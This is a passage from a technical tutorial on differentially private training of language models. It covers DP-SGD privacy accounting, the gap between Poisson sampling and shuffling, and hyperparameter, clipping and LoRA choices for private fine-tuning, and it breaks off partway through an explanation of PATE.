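Abadi and colleagues calculated the privacy loss for q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, or about 100 passes through the data. Their example shows what each part of the calculation contributes.

If Anna's example were certain to be in the batch, one step would have an ε of about 0.93. But her example has only a 1% chance of being in the batch, and the rest of the time the step runs exactly as it would if her record did not exist.

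Let P₀ be the probability of some outcome without Anna's example in the batch, and P₁ its probability with it. DP for the noisy sum means that P₁ ≤ e^ε P₀ + δ. With her record in the dataset, the probability of the outcome is therefore

(1 − q)P₀ + qP₁ ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1))P₀ + qδ.

The same (ε, δ) bound holds with the datasets swapped. One randomly sampled step thus has the smaller budget

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), δ′ = qδ.

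This effect is called privacy amplification by sampling. In the 2016 example, it reduces ε for one step from 0.93 to about 0.015, and δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷. It works only if the attacker doesn't know which steps used Anna's record, because ε is still 0.93 for any step the attacker knows included it.

The next problem is how to add up 10,000 such steps. The methods below all describe the same training run with the same noise.

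| Method | ε after 10,000 steps | δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic composition (adding the values of ε) | about 152 | 10⁻³ |
| Strong composition | 9.34 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Moments accountant | 1.26 | 10⁻⁵ |

Strong composition is a general theorem about combining many private computations. It applies to any mechanism with a given ε and δ, so it cannot use the specific shape of Gaussian noise. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which takes that shape into account.

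### Privacy loss as a random quantity

Simple addition gives such a high total because it treats every step as if it revealed the maximum. The amount a step actually reveals depends on the noise drawn. The privacy loss of an outcome o is

c(o) = ln(Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o]),

where D contains Anna's record and D′ does not. (For continuous outcomes, the formula uses probability densities.) It is the amount by which seeing o should raise the logarithm of an attacker's odds that Anna was in the data.

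If Anna's example is certain to be in a batch and σ = 4, the privacy loss follows a normal distribution with mean 1/(2σ²), or 0.031, and standard deviation 1/σ, or 0.25. The loss is negative about 45% of the time, when the noise makes her absence look more likely than her presence.

The privacy losses from the T training steps add up, with positive and negative losses partly cancelling. The mean of the total loss grows in proportion to T, but its spread grows only in proportion to √T. A privacy accountant has to show that a total loss far above ε is very unlikely, and δ sets how unlikely it must be.

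### The moments accountant and Rényi DP

Abadi and colleagues describe the distribution of the privacy loss through a set of numbers called log moments. For each positive λ,

α(λ) = ln E[exp(λc)],

where E is the average over the outcomes of a step, taken for the worst possible pair of neighbouring datasets. The exponential gives large losses a heavy weight, so a small α(λ) means that large losses are rare. The accounting then takes three steps:

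1. Calculate α(λ) for one training step at many values of λ. For the sampled Gaussian mechanism, this is a numerical integral that depends only on q and σ.
2. Multiply by T, because log moments add across steps.
3. For the chosen δ, calculate (T·α(λ) + ln(1/δ)) / λ at each λ, and report the smallest result as ε.

In the 2016 example, the best whole-number λ is 19. One step contributes 0.00124, so 10,000 steps contribute 12.4. Since ln(1/δ) is 11.5, ε is (12.4 + 11.5)/19, or 1.26.

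Abadi and colleagues also proved that the noise needed for a given budget is roughly proportional to q√(T ln(1/δ))/ε. Quadrupling the number of steps should therefore roughly double ε if the noise stays the same. With 40,000 steps, the moments accountant gives an ε of 2.55, while strong composition gives 24.22.

Rényi DP, which Ilya Mironov introduced in 2017, turns this bookkeeping into a privacy definition. It bounds a mechanism's privacy loss at each order a = λ + 1 by α(λ)/λ. These bounds also add across steps, and a formula converts the total into (ε, δ). The zCDP budgets of Google's keyboard models are a special case in which the bound at every order a is at most ρa.

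A Rényi accountant computes an upper bound on ε. The bound can be higher than the true value because it comes from a general inequality about the tails of distributions, which is usually not exact for the distribution at hand.

### Numerical accountants

Current accountants avoid much of this overstatement by working with the whole distribution of the privacy loss, known as the privacy loss distribution (PLD). The program calculates the distribution for one step on a fine grid. It then combines T copies using the fast Fourier transform, a quick method for finding the distribution of a sum. Finally, it finds δ for any ε from

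δ = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−c))].

Here c is the total loss over the run. The program computes δ for both orders of the two datasets and keeps the larger value. Rounding the losses up on the grid gives an upper bound on δ, and rounding them down gives a lower bound. The gap between the bounds shows how precise the answer is.

Accountants can differ by a large margin in the ε they give for the same run. Li, Tramèr and colleagues fine-tuned models to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset. They set the noise so that Rényi accounting gave ε = 3 for one run and ε = 8 for another. A numerical accountant gave 2.41 and 6.69 for the same runs. The choice of accountant didn't change the model or its protection, but a team using the numerical accountant from the start could have reached ε = 3 with less noise.

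They also reported ε = 1.73 for the ε = 3 run, using a method based on the central limit theorem. This method approximates the total privacy loss with a bell curve, which becomes accurate only as the number of steps grows. It can understate the true ε, as it did here, so 1.73 is not a valid guarantee. Two papers that both report ε = 2 may therefore describe models with different levels of protection if they used different accountants.

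The accountant computes ε from only q, σ, T and δ. C does not affect the result because the noise scales with it, and neither do the size of the model or the content of the data. A team can calculate ε before training, or choose a budget and solve for σ. Abadi and colleagues fixed the number of steps and the privacy settings in advance, because standard accounting does not automatically hold if a team changes them in response to intermediate results.

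All these calculations assume that the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step, although most projects release only the final weights. Hiding the intermediate steps gives a lower ε for some simple models. However, *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai that, with random sampling, no such improvement is possible in general. A better result would need further assumptions about the model's loss function.

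### Proofs use random sampling, but many programs shuffle

The accounting above requires step 1 of the algorithm to draw each example independently, which is called Poisson sampling. Batch sizes therefore vary, and an example may appear in several batches or none. A run equivalent to three passes through the data leaves out about 5% of the examples.

Most training programs instead shuffle the dataset, cut it into batches of equal size, and use every example once per pass. This is faster because the program can read data from disk in sequence. Equal batches also suit compilers for graphics processors, because these compilers may have to recompile the training step whenever the batch size changes.

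Abadi and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that they shuffled the data in practice but assumed independent sampling in the analysis "for ease". Many later projects did the same. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) still treats shuffling as the method that practical implementations use.

Shuffling can reveal more than Poisson sampling because its batches are not independent. Suppose every gradient is a single number, Anna's is +1 and everyone else's is −1. With batches of b examples, every batch without Anna has a sum of exactly −b before the noise is added. Her batch has a sum of −b + 2, or −b + 1 if her record is blanked out. If the noise is low enough, an attacker who knows the other records can find the batch that stands out, and the random order gives Anna little protection. Poisson sampling includes each record independently, so knowing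 which batches contain the other records doesn't reveal which contain hers.

### How much shuffling can raise ε

In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) compared the guarantees for 10,000 steps in a single pass, with δ = 10⁻⁶. The table also shows the result of processing the data in a fixed order without shuffling.

| σ | Poisson sampling | Shuffling | Fixed order |
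| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | ε below 1.96 | ε above 10.994 | ε about 10.997 |
| 1.3 | ε below 0.031 | ε above 0.26 | – |

At σ = 0.5, the true ε with shuffling is more than five times the value a Poisson accountant would compute, and shuffling gives hardly more privacy than leaving the data in a known order. At σ = 1.3, the true ε with shuffling is more than eight times the accountant's value, though still small in absolute terms. The shuffling figures are lower bounds, so the real values could be higher.

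The difference between Poisson sampling and shuffling can also be large in δ, the size of the exception the guarantee allows. *Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with σ = 0.4 and 10,000 steps. At ε = 4, Poisson sampling satisfies the guarantee with a δ of about 0.000012, while shuffling needs a δ of at least 0.226.

*Scalable DP-SGD* found large gaps between Poisson sampling and shuffling even over several passes, whether the program reshuffled the data each time or kept the same order. At high ε, however, Poisson sampling may need more noise than shuffling. A Poisson figure is therefore not a reliable upper or lower bound for a shuffled run.

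These results use data designed to make shuffling leak as much as possible, so real training may leak less. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) tested this in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* by attacking trained models and converting the attackers' success into a lower bound on ε. With a strong attacker, that bound was up to four times the stated ε.

The measured privacy loss depended heavily on batch size. For a small image classifier with a stated ε of 1, attacks gave a measured ε of at least 3.46 with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. Private fine-tuning usually uses large batches, so a typical project may leak less than the worst cases suggest. But the 0.96 result does not prove that ε = 1 holds, because a better attack could give a higher value.

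Faulty shuffling leaks more. Annamalai and colleagues tested programs that shuffle only part of the data and programs that form batches first and then shuffle their order. They found these variants in 2.6% of the public code repositories they examined, all for non-private training. When the stated ε was 0.1, the actual ε was at least 0.29 with partial shuffling and at least 1.00 with batch shuffling.

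For large text collections, many data loaders keep a limited buffer of examples, return one at random and replace it with the next from the file. With a buffer of 10,000, the 500,000th example in the file cannot be among the first 490,000 used. An attacker who knows the file order can therefore rule out many of the batches that might have contained a given example. Chua, Kumar and colleagues warn that this kind of shuffling needs its own privacy analysis.

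### Sampling methods that match the accounting

Chua, Kumar and colleagues propose a version of Poisson sampling with a maximum batch size B. If a random batch is too large, the program drops the excess examples at random. If it is too small, the program adds dummy examples with zero weight. Every batch then has the same size for the compiler, and the accountant adds a small amount to δ:

T · (1 + e^ε) · Pr[batch size > B].

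The maximum batch size only needs to be modestly larger than the expected size to keep the added δ small. Capping batches at 1,300 when the expected size is 1,000 adds less than 10⁻¹² to δ over 10,000 steps at ε = 3. *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (Ganesh, 2025) gives a more exact calculation.

Chua, Kumar and colleagues sample correctly from datasets too large for memory by first drawing a list of batch numbers for each example and then grouping the examples by batch. In their test on a dataset of 46 million online advertisements, private models trained this way performed about as well as models trained with shuffling at the same σ.

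Balls-and-bins sampling is closer to ordinary shuffling. In each pass, it assigns every example to one random batch, independently of the other examples. A program can do this by shuffling the data and cutting it into batches of random rather than equal sizes. *Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD* proves that balls-and-bins sampling is always at least as private as shuffling into equal batches. In the settings tested, it was also about as private as Poisson sampling or more private. Its accounting is harder and relies on random simulation to estimate δ.

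### What current software does

The main libraries differ in how much of this they handle for the user.

- **Opacus**, for the PyTorch framework, can replace the user's data loader with one that uses Poisson sampling. Opacus' *Privacy Engine* page lists three accountants: `rdp` (Rényi), `prv` (numerical) and `gdp`, a Gaussian method. A team that needs a strict guarantee should avoid a Gaussian approximation, for the reason seen in the SST-2 run.
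- **JAX-Privacy**, Google's library for the JAX framework, offers both Poisson and balls-and-bins sampling. JAX Privacy's *jax_privacy.batch_selection.CyclicPoissonSampling* has an optional maximum batch size. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *JAX-Privacy*, state that shuffling into fixed batches "invalidates the privacy guarantee", but the library leaves the final choice to the user.
- **TensorFlow Privacy** has a function that calculates the guarantee and reminds users that it assumes Poisson sampling.
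- **NVIDIA** has a language-model tool whose defaults, according to NVIDIA's *privacy args*, are `poisson_sampling=False` and `use_prv=True`. Anyone using these defaults should check that the numerical accountant matches the way the program forms its batches.

Poisson sampling can still be applied incorrectly when a large batch does not fit in memory. Developers often process several small batches and add up their gradients before updating the weights. Opacus' *intro to advanced features* tutorial explains that two small Poisson batches are not equivalent to one large Poisson batch. The same example can appear in both and contribute up to 2C to the sum, twice the amount the noise is calibrated to hide. The program should draw the large batch first and then split it for processing.

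McKenna and colleagues call such mistakes silent failures, because a program that adds too little noise trains smoothly and produces a more accurate model. Their library attaches the sensitivity to the clipping function, so the noise setting is less likely to be inconsistent with the clipping norm C.

A team that has already trained with fixed-size shuffled batches can still state a valid guarantee by using the ε for a fixed order, since shuffling never gives less protection. That ε is easy to calculate because E passes with noise multiplier σ are equivalent to a single Gaussian mechanism with noise σ/√E. For the 2016 example, with σ = 4 and 100 passes, the effective noise is 0.4 and ε is about 13.2, compared with 1.26 under Poisson sampling. The true ε for shuffling may be much lower than 13.2, but nobody has yet found an exact calculation, and the known bounds help mainly when the noise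 is already heavy.

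## Setting up a language model for DP-SGD fine-tuning

A team that has chosen its privacy unit and budget still has to choose a batch size, a learning rate, a clipping norm, a form for the task and the weights to train. Settings copied from ordinary fine-tuning can ruin the result, as a comparison of two attempts to train all the weights of RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, shows. Both used MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 33.5% accuracy for this baseline at ε = 4, about what guessing among three answers would give. Li and colleagues, whose DP-Adam experiments from 2021 appeared in the previous section, got 82.5% at the stricter ε = 3.

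Zheng and colleagues used batches of 32 and a clipping norm of 10, while Li and colleagues used batches of several thousand and a clipping norm of 0.1. The runs differed in other ways too, but batch size and clipping norm largely determine how much noise each update contains.

### Batch size and learning rate

Developers usually fine-tune with small batches and a low learning rate. Li and colleagues varied both while training GPT-2 to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences, with ε = 3 and a fixed number of passes through the data. The best models used large batches and high learning rates, and scored about 62 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text. Models trained with the usual small batches and low rates did considerably worse.

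To explain the effect of batch size, Li and colleagues define an effective noise multiplier,

σ_eff = σN/B,

where N is the number of examples in the dataset and B is the expected batch size. The noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B per weight, which equals C·σ_eff/N. For a given dataset and clipping norm, σ_eff therefore measures the noise in one update.

Suppose a hospital has 50,000 notes and trains for 10 passes with ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵ per note. The moments accountant gives roughly these values:

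| | Batches of 50 | Batches of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling rate q | 0.1% | 2% |
| Number of updates | 10,000 | 500 |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Effective noise multiplier σN/B | 680 | 56 |

Each note is more likely to be included in a larger batch, so σ has to rise. But when the batch grows 20-fold, σ less than doubles, so the noise in each update falls by a factor of 12. Smaller batches allow 20 times as many updates, and some of the noise cancels across them, but this reduces it by a factor of only about √20, or 4.5.

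The learning rate has to rise because training now takes 500 updates instead of 10,000. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh suggested in 2020 that developers scale the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Their rule assumes that σ grows with the square root of q. Under that assumption, σ would be 0.25 for the batches of 50 above, but those batches need 0.68. Li and colleagues found that the rule fails at sampling rates below about 0.4%.

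If computing time allows, a team can also keep the number of updates fixed and enlarge the batch, which means more passes through the data. Li and colleagues found that this almost always improved the model at the same privacy budget.

When the batch is too small or the learning rate too low, the model barely improves on the pretrained one. A trial run on public text can show which is the cause. If the model trains well with σ set to zero, noise is the problem and the batch should be larger. If it still barely improves, the learning rate is probably too low. A loss that fluctuates or rises even without noise suggests that the learning rate is too high.

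Li and colleagues' defaults are reasonable for a first attempt: a batch size of 1,024 for a dataset of just over 40,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.001, 10 passes over the data and no weight decay. For larger datasets, they kept the sampling rate the same and increased the batch size in proportion. Under this approach, a team that found a batch size of 1,000 best for 50,000 notes would use 10,000 for 500,000.

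### Clipping norm

The noise in the summed gradient has standard deviation σC, regardless of how long the individual gradients are. If most of them have length 1, raising C from 1 to 10 makes the noise ten times as large without changing those gradients. Lowering C from 1 to 0.1 shrinks both those gradients and the noise to a tenth of their size, so their ratio stays the same.

Setting the clipping threshold C too low does little harm with DP-Adam, which rescales its updates, but setting it too high adds enough noise to overwhelm the gradients. With plain DP-SGD, a lower C calls for a higher learning rate. Li and colleagues got their best models with a C so small that it clipped almost every gradient throughout training.

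If almost no gradients exceed the clipping threshold C, that is a sign that C is too large. Measuring the share that exceed C on private examples can leak information about them, so a team should measure it in a trial run on public text or count the measurement against the privacy budget.

Some newer methods adjust C during training without counting the adjustment against the privacy budget. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to set a separate C for each LoRA adapter and a single σ for all of them during fine-tuning. Across four models, from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, they report perplexity on average 5.4% lower than with seven other methods at the same stated budget.

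That budget is probably too low, for two reasons. The controller reads the exact losses and gradient lengths of private examples, but the formula for ε doesn't account for those readings. The method also clips each adapter separately, so with 12 adapters, one example can change all 12 sums at once. This reduces the effective noise multiplier to σ/√12, but the formula uses σ.

*DP-Adam-AC* (Yang, 2025) also sets the clipping threshold C from exact gradient lengths. DC-SGD, one of the seven methods that Khadangi and colleagues compared with their own, instead estimates those lengths from a differentially private histogram.

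### Turning classification into word prediction

To build a classifier, developers usually put a new layer with random weights on top of the pretrained model and train it to output a category number. Under DP-SGD, that layer has to be trained with noisy gradients. Li and colleagues avoided adding a new layer by putting "It was" and a blank at the end of each film review, then comparing the probabilities RoBERTa gave to "great" and "terrible" for the blank. RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in missing words, so it could already do most of what this task requires.

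On the SST-2 film reviews at ε = 3, the change raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy from 86.1% to 91.9%, but it made almost no difference on MNLI. Better answer words added another one or two points on SST-2 in private training, while the choice of words had no significant effect in ordinary training. Starting close to the task matters more in private training because the noise makes new skills harder to learn.

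A team can test a template's wording on public examples before using any privacy budget, because a pretrained model with a good template should do better than chance. Generative models don't need a template for text generation, because they were already pretrained to predict the next word.

The pretraining text matters too. DialoGPT, which was pretrained on Reddit conversations, had a perplexity 1.1 lower than a GPT-2 of similar size after non-private fine-tuning on chat data, and 3.0 lower after fine-tuning at ε = 3. A company with private support chats should therefore look for a base model pretrained on many conversations.

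### Memory and ghost clipping

Each example's gradient has one number for every trainable weight. At four bytes per number, one GPT-2 gradient takes about 0.5 GB, so a batch of 1,000 examples would need about 500 GB. A program can process the batch a few examples at a time and keep only the running sum of clipped gradients, but larger models may not leave room for even one example's gradient. Li and colleagues could not train GPT-2-large on a 24 GB graphics card with the 2021 version of Opacus, even one example at a time.

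A developer who runs out of memory may clip the combined gradient of a small group of examples. Yang does this, letting a group of m examples contribute a gradient of length up to mC. This has the same flaw as clipping a batch's average, because one example can change the sum by up to 2mC while the noise still has standard deviation σC. With groups of four, the noise would need to be eight times as large to support the stated guarantee.

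Ghost clipping saves memory without weakening the privacy guarantee. It computes the length of each example's gradient, which is all that clipping requires, without forming the gradient.

Consider one linear layer with weight matrix W and a text of T tokens. At token k, the layer receives a vector aₖ and outputs W·aₖ. Ordinary backpropagation supplies gₖ, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The example's gradient for W is then

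G = Σₖ gₖaₖᵀ.

The entry of G in row s and column r is Σₖ gₖ,ₛ·aₖ,ᵣ. Squaring it gives a sum over all pairs of tokens k and l. Adding up the squares over every row and column then lets the inputs and the output gradients separate:

‖G‖² = Σₖ Σₗ (aₖ · aₗ)(gₖ · gₗ).

Suppose two tokens have inputs (1, 2) and (0, 1) and output gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1). The dot products of the inputs are 5 for the first token with itself, 2 for the pair and 1 for the second with itself. The dot products of the gradients, in the same order, are 1, 1 and 2. The pair counts twice, once in each order, so ‖G‖² = 5·1 + 2·(2·1) + 1·2 = 11. Computing G directly gives the rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), whose squared entries also sum to 11.

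The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once, and use the identity to compute each example's squared gradient length in every layer.
2. Add these up over the layers and take the square root to get the full length ‖gᵢ‖ for example i.
3. Compute the scaling factor cᵢ = min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
4. Run backwards again on the weighted loss Σᵢ cᵢ·lossᵢ. The result is exactly the sum of the clipped gradients.
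5. Add the noise as usual.

The saving shrinks as the text gets longer. GPT-2's embedding layer has about 38 million weights, while the two tables of products for a 300-token text hold 180,000 numbers. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the saving disappears at around 2,900 tokens, which a long discharge letter could exceed. Step 2 also assumes that no two layers share weights. Many language models use the same weights to read and to write words, and a program that ignores this can underestimate the gradient's length and clip too little.

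In Li and colleagues' tests, ghost clipping was three times as memory-efficient as Opacus and allowed batches almost as large as in ordinary training, but it requires a second backward pass.

Opacus has since added ghost clipping as an option. JAX Privacy computes and clips per-example gradients in small groups of a configurable size, then sums them. Both can calculate σ from a target privacy budget, but the user has to choose the batch size, learning rate and clipping norm.

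### All the weights, or LoRA?

LoRA greatly reduces the memory needed for per-example gradients. It freezes a weight matrix W of size a × b and adds a trainable product LR, where L is a × r, R is r × b, and the rank r is small. On GPT-2 with r = 4, LoRA trains about 150,000 numbers instead of 125 million. A thousand per-example gradients then take about 0.6 GB, so ghost clipping is often unnecessary.

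In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2022) also argue that adding noise only to L and R should give better accuracy. Noise in L and R can push the model in only a few directions, while noise in every weight pushes it in all directions and may erase what it learned in pretraining. By this reasoning, noise in every weight should harm large models most, because their noise vectors are the longest.

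Yet large models lose less accuracy when trained privately. Using LoRA-style methods at ε = 6.7, Yu and colleagues found that private training reduced accuracy on MNLI by 4.1 points for RoBERTa-base and 2.4 points for RoBERTa-large. Li and colleagues also got better results with larger models, but they trained every weight. They tuned their settings on the smallest model of each family, so the settings did not favour the large ones.

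A bound from Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, suggests where the worry goes wrong. It puts the expected damage from one update's noise at up to

½βη²·d·σ²C²,

where d is the number of trained weights, η is the learning rate and β limits how sharply the loss can curve. The bound allows for the worst curvature in all d directions. If the loss of a pretrained model hardly changes in most directions, noise there does little damage, and d greatly overstates the problem. Yu and colleagues point to earlier evidence that larger pretrained models need fewer directions for fine-tuning, but they did not test this explanation under DP.

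Direct comparisons don't show a general advantage for LoRA. In the table, the restaurant task results come from Li and colleagues, the classification averages from Sha and colleagues, and the Enron email results from Kunwar and Gupta (2026), *Privacy Enhanced PEFT*.

| Model and task | ε | All weights | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, restaurant sentences (BLEU, higher is better) | 3 | 61.5 | 58.2 |
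| | 8 | 63.2 | 63.4 |
| GPT-2, Enron emails (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.5 | 28.8 | 29.3 |
| | 5 | 24.9 | 26.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, four classification tasks (%) | 1 | 73.0 | 71.3 |
| | 10 | 75.1 | 76.0 |
| OPT-350M, the same four tasks (%) | 1 | 59.9 | 56.2 |
| | 10 | 67.3 | 60.0 |

LoRA does relatively better on the restaurant task and RoBERTa-large when the budget is looser. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, offer a possible reason. With noise E_L and E_R in the two matrices, their product becomes

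(L + E_L)(R + E_R) = LR + L·E_R + E_L·R + E_L·E_R.

The last term grows with the square of σ. In a simulation with a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, LoRA disturbed the weights less than full fine-tuning at small σ and more at large σ. Liu and colleagues therefore update the two matrices in turn, which removes the last term within each step, though each matrix still carries noise from earlier steps. Their largest reported gain is on image classification with data spread over many devices, so the method's value for an ordinary text project is uncertain.

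LoRA's clearest benefits are lower memory use and small files that can be stored separately for each task. A team that has the hardware to train all the weights should try both LoRA and full fine-tuning in its public rehearsal. If LoRA does much better, the team should check its settings and code. Zheng and colleagues report 88.8% for LoRA and 75.9% for full fine-tuning on SST-2, but they used the small batches and large clipping norm described earlier. Li and colleagues traced another published failure of full fine-tuning to a bug in low-precision arithmetic.

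### Selective, subspace and tensor-train fine-tuning

Several methods from 2026 try to reduce the noise further by restricting which changes the training can make. DP-SelFT, from Sha and colleagues, trains only some of the model's layers and chooses them with synthetic text:

1. A commercial language model writes candidate texts from a general prompt such as "write a movie review". This uses no private data.
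2. Each private example votes for the candidate most similar to it. The program adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the most popular candidates and labels them by a second noisy vote. This costs ε = 0.3.
3. For each possible set of layers, the program trains a temporary model on some of the synthetic texts and tests it on the rest. During this training it adds the most damaging disturbance it can find of the same size as the DP noise.
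4. It trains the best set of layers on the private data with the rest of the budget.

The better of DP-SelFT's two versions, with and without LoRA, beat the best baseline by an average of 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points across two models and three privacy budgets. Each run used only 1,024 private examples, so the gains may differ on larger datasets. The harsh disturbance in step 3 was essential. On MNLI at ε = 1, DP-SelFT reached 77.0%, compared with 76.3% for training every layer and 67.1% for choosing layers with ordinary random noise.

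Much of the benefit is available without choosing layers. On MNLI at ε = 5, plain LoRA scored 79.8%. Training first on synthetic text written by GPT-4o raised this to 81.9%. DP-SelFT with LoRA and the same synthetic training scored 82.4%, so choosing layers added only half a point.

The subspace method of Zheng and colleagues trains in only 32 or 64 directions. It first fine-tunes all the weights for one pass, saving snapshots of them. A singular value decomposition of the snapshots then finds the directions in which the weights moved most. In the main training, the program projects each example's gradient onto those directions, clips and adds noise there, and converts the result back into a weight update. For a model with 125 million weights, the noise vector is about 2,000 times shorter in 32 directions than in all 125 million.

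Zheng and colleagues report 93.2% accuracy on SST-2 at ε = 4, compared with 89.1% for their best baseline. But accuracy depends heavily on how they obtain the directions from data. It fell to 78.9% when they used ε = 3 to find the directions privately and ε = 1 for the main training, and was 90.1% when they took the directions from IMDB, another set of film reviews.

The main result appears to use directions computed from SST-2 itself without added noise. If so, the ε = 4 guarantee does not cover the whole procedure. The 90.1% result is sound if the IMDB reviews count as public, but Li and colleagues reached 91.9% at ε = 3 by fine-tuning all the weights of the same model with a fill-in-the-blank template, so the subspace method has yet to beat a simple, well-tuned one.

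Tensor-train LoRA, which Kunwar and Gupta adapted to DP-SGD, trains even fewer parameters than LoRA. It splits the dimensions of a weight matrix into factors, such as 768 = 64 × 4 × 3, and assigns a small three-dimensional array to each factor. Multiplying one slice from each array gives one entry of the weight change. For a 768 × 2,304 matrix in GPT-2, rank-2 LoRA trains 6,144 parameters and the tensor-train version trains 324. Kunwar and Gupta extended ghost clipping to these arrays by saving the intermediate results of the multiplication.

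On the Enron emails, this lowered average perplexity from 29.3 with LoRA to 27.5 at ε = 0.5, and from 26.4 to 25.0 at ε = 5. It also beat LoRA at every budget on the Penn Treebank, a set of newspaper articles, although training all the weights did better still. Without privacy, the tensor-train version was worse than LoRA on both datasets, which supports the idea that its advantage comes from handling noise better.

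The settings may explain part of the gain. All three methods used batches of 32, but the tensor-train version used a learning rate of 0.005 and full fine-tuning used 0.0001. High learning rates tend to help under DP-SGD, so a fair test would tune each method separately with large batches.

### The privacy cost of trying settings

Each experiment to test these choices on private data uses some of the privacy budget. Suppose a team trains 20 models at ε = 3, each with different settings, and releases the one that scores best on held-out private notes. Under basic composition, the total is ε = 60. Tighter privacy accounting lowers that, but the total for 20 runs is still more than four times the ε of one run. All 20 runs count even if the team releases only the best model, because one patient's notes may have determined which model scored best. The scores also reveal something about the patients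 whose notes were held out.

The simplest remedy is to tune on public data. Li and colleagues searched for settings only on the restaurant task and reused them almost unchanged on other tasks. A hospital could do the same with published case reports, as long as the number of examples, text length and budget match those of the real run. If the public text is a poor match, the model will be somewhat less accurate, but its privacy guarantee won't change.

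A second remedy is to tune on differentially private synthetic text. DP-SelFT uses such text to choose layers, but a team could choose a learning rate or clipping norm in the same way. The team can run any number of trials on this text without using more of the privacy budget, because the trials are post-processing. Generating the text can also take only a small part of the budget. When Sha and colleagues varied the amount allocated to synthetic text from 0.1 to 1.0, out of a total of ε = 5, DP-SelFT's accuracy on MNLI stayed between 78.8% and 79.9%. The trials should include clipping and noise, because the best settings for ordinary training are often bad for DP-SGD.

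Private selection lets a team tune settings on the private data itself. The team draws a secret random number of trials, picks settings at random for each, trains and scores every model under DP, and releases only the best. Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar proved in 2019 that, with a suitable distribution for the number of trials and δ = 0, the total ε is at most about three times that of a single trial, however many trials take place. Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke later extended this kind of analysis to Rényi DP, which suits DP-SGD better. Even so, under the threefold bound, a hospital that limits its total ε to 3 would have to run every trial at ε = 1, including the one that produces the final model.

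## How PATE works and how its budget is counted

PATE adds noise only to the votes that pass from the teachers to the student, whereas DP-SGD adds it during training. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced PATE in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. They designed it for classification, where every input has one right answer from a fixed list, and tested it mainly on images of digits.

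### From private records to a released student

The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the private data into n shares that do not overlap.
2. Train one teacher on each share, by any method.
3. Show the teachers a public input that has no label, and count their votes for each possible answer.
4. Add a separate random draw to each count, and release only the answer with the highest noisy count.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a limited number of public inputs, and train the student on the answers.
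6. Release the student. Keep the teachers and the vote counts secret.

The teachers train without noise, so their weights may contain memorised records. A team could keep the weights hidden and let users query the noisy vote directly, but every answer would use some of the privacy budget, and the service would have to stop when the budget ran out. The student avoids this because its training uses a limited number of answers. Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, so using or publishing the student afterwards consumes no more of the budget.

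The inputs in step 3 must really be public, because the student trains on them directly and the guarantee does not cover them.

### One record, one vote

Anna's record is in one share, so only one teacher trains on it. Papernot and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that adding or removing her record may change that teacher's vote on every public input. With 250 teachers, the other 249 votes stay the same. The analysis assumes nothing about how teachers learn, so they can be neural networks, decision trees or any other model, and their training needs no clipping.

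The argument holds only if removing Anna's record leaves every other record with the same teacher. A program that cuts an ordered list of records into equal blocks violates this condition. If the first record is removed, one record moves across each later boundary, and nearly every teacher's share changes. The program should instead assign each record independently of the others, for example by hashing the patient's ID.

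Assigning notes by patient ID also sends all of a patient's notes to the same teacher, so the guarantee covers the whole patient without extra noise. If ten notes were spread over ten shares, they could change ten votes. The distinction between removing and replacing a record matters less than in DP-SGD. If the replacement goes into the same share, either change affects only one teacher, so ε is the same.

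Some later variants use the link between records and votes to give people different privacy budgets. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two of them. One variant gives several teachers copies of the data from people who accept a higher ε, and the other gives more weight to the votes of teachers trained on data from these people.

### The Laplace rule

Let nⱼ(x) be the number of teachers who choose answer j for input x. The original PATE releases

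argmaxⱼ { nⱼ(x) + Lap(1/γ) },

the answer j with the highest noisy count. Lap(1/γ) is a draw from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has an average size of 1/γ. With γ = 0.05, the noise in each count averages 20 votes in one direction or the other.

When a teacher switches its vote, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1. Laplace noise of this scale gives ε = γ for a change of 1 in one count, so the two changes together give ε = 2γ. Each released answer is therefore (2γ, 0)-differentially private, however many possible answers there are.

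Two slips in the original paper can mislead anyone who copies its settings. A large γ means less noise and weaker privacy, as Papernot and colleagues explain later in the paper, but at one point they write that it gives strong privacy. They also describe γ = 0.05 as a budget of 0.05 per query, although their theorem gives 2γ, or 0.1. Their formula for the total budget uses 2γ.

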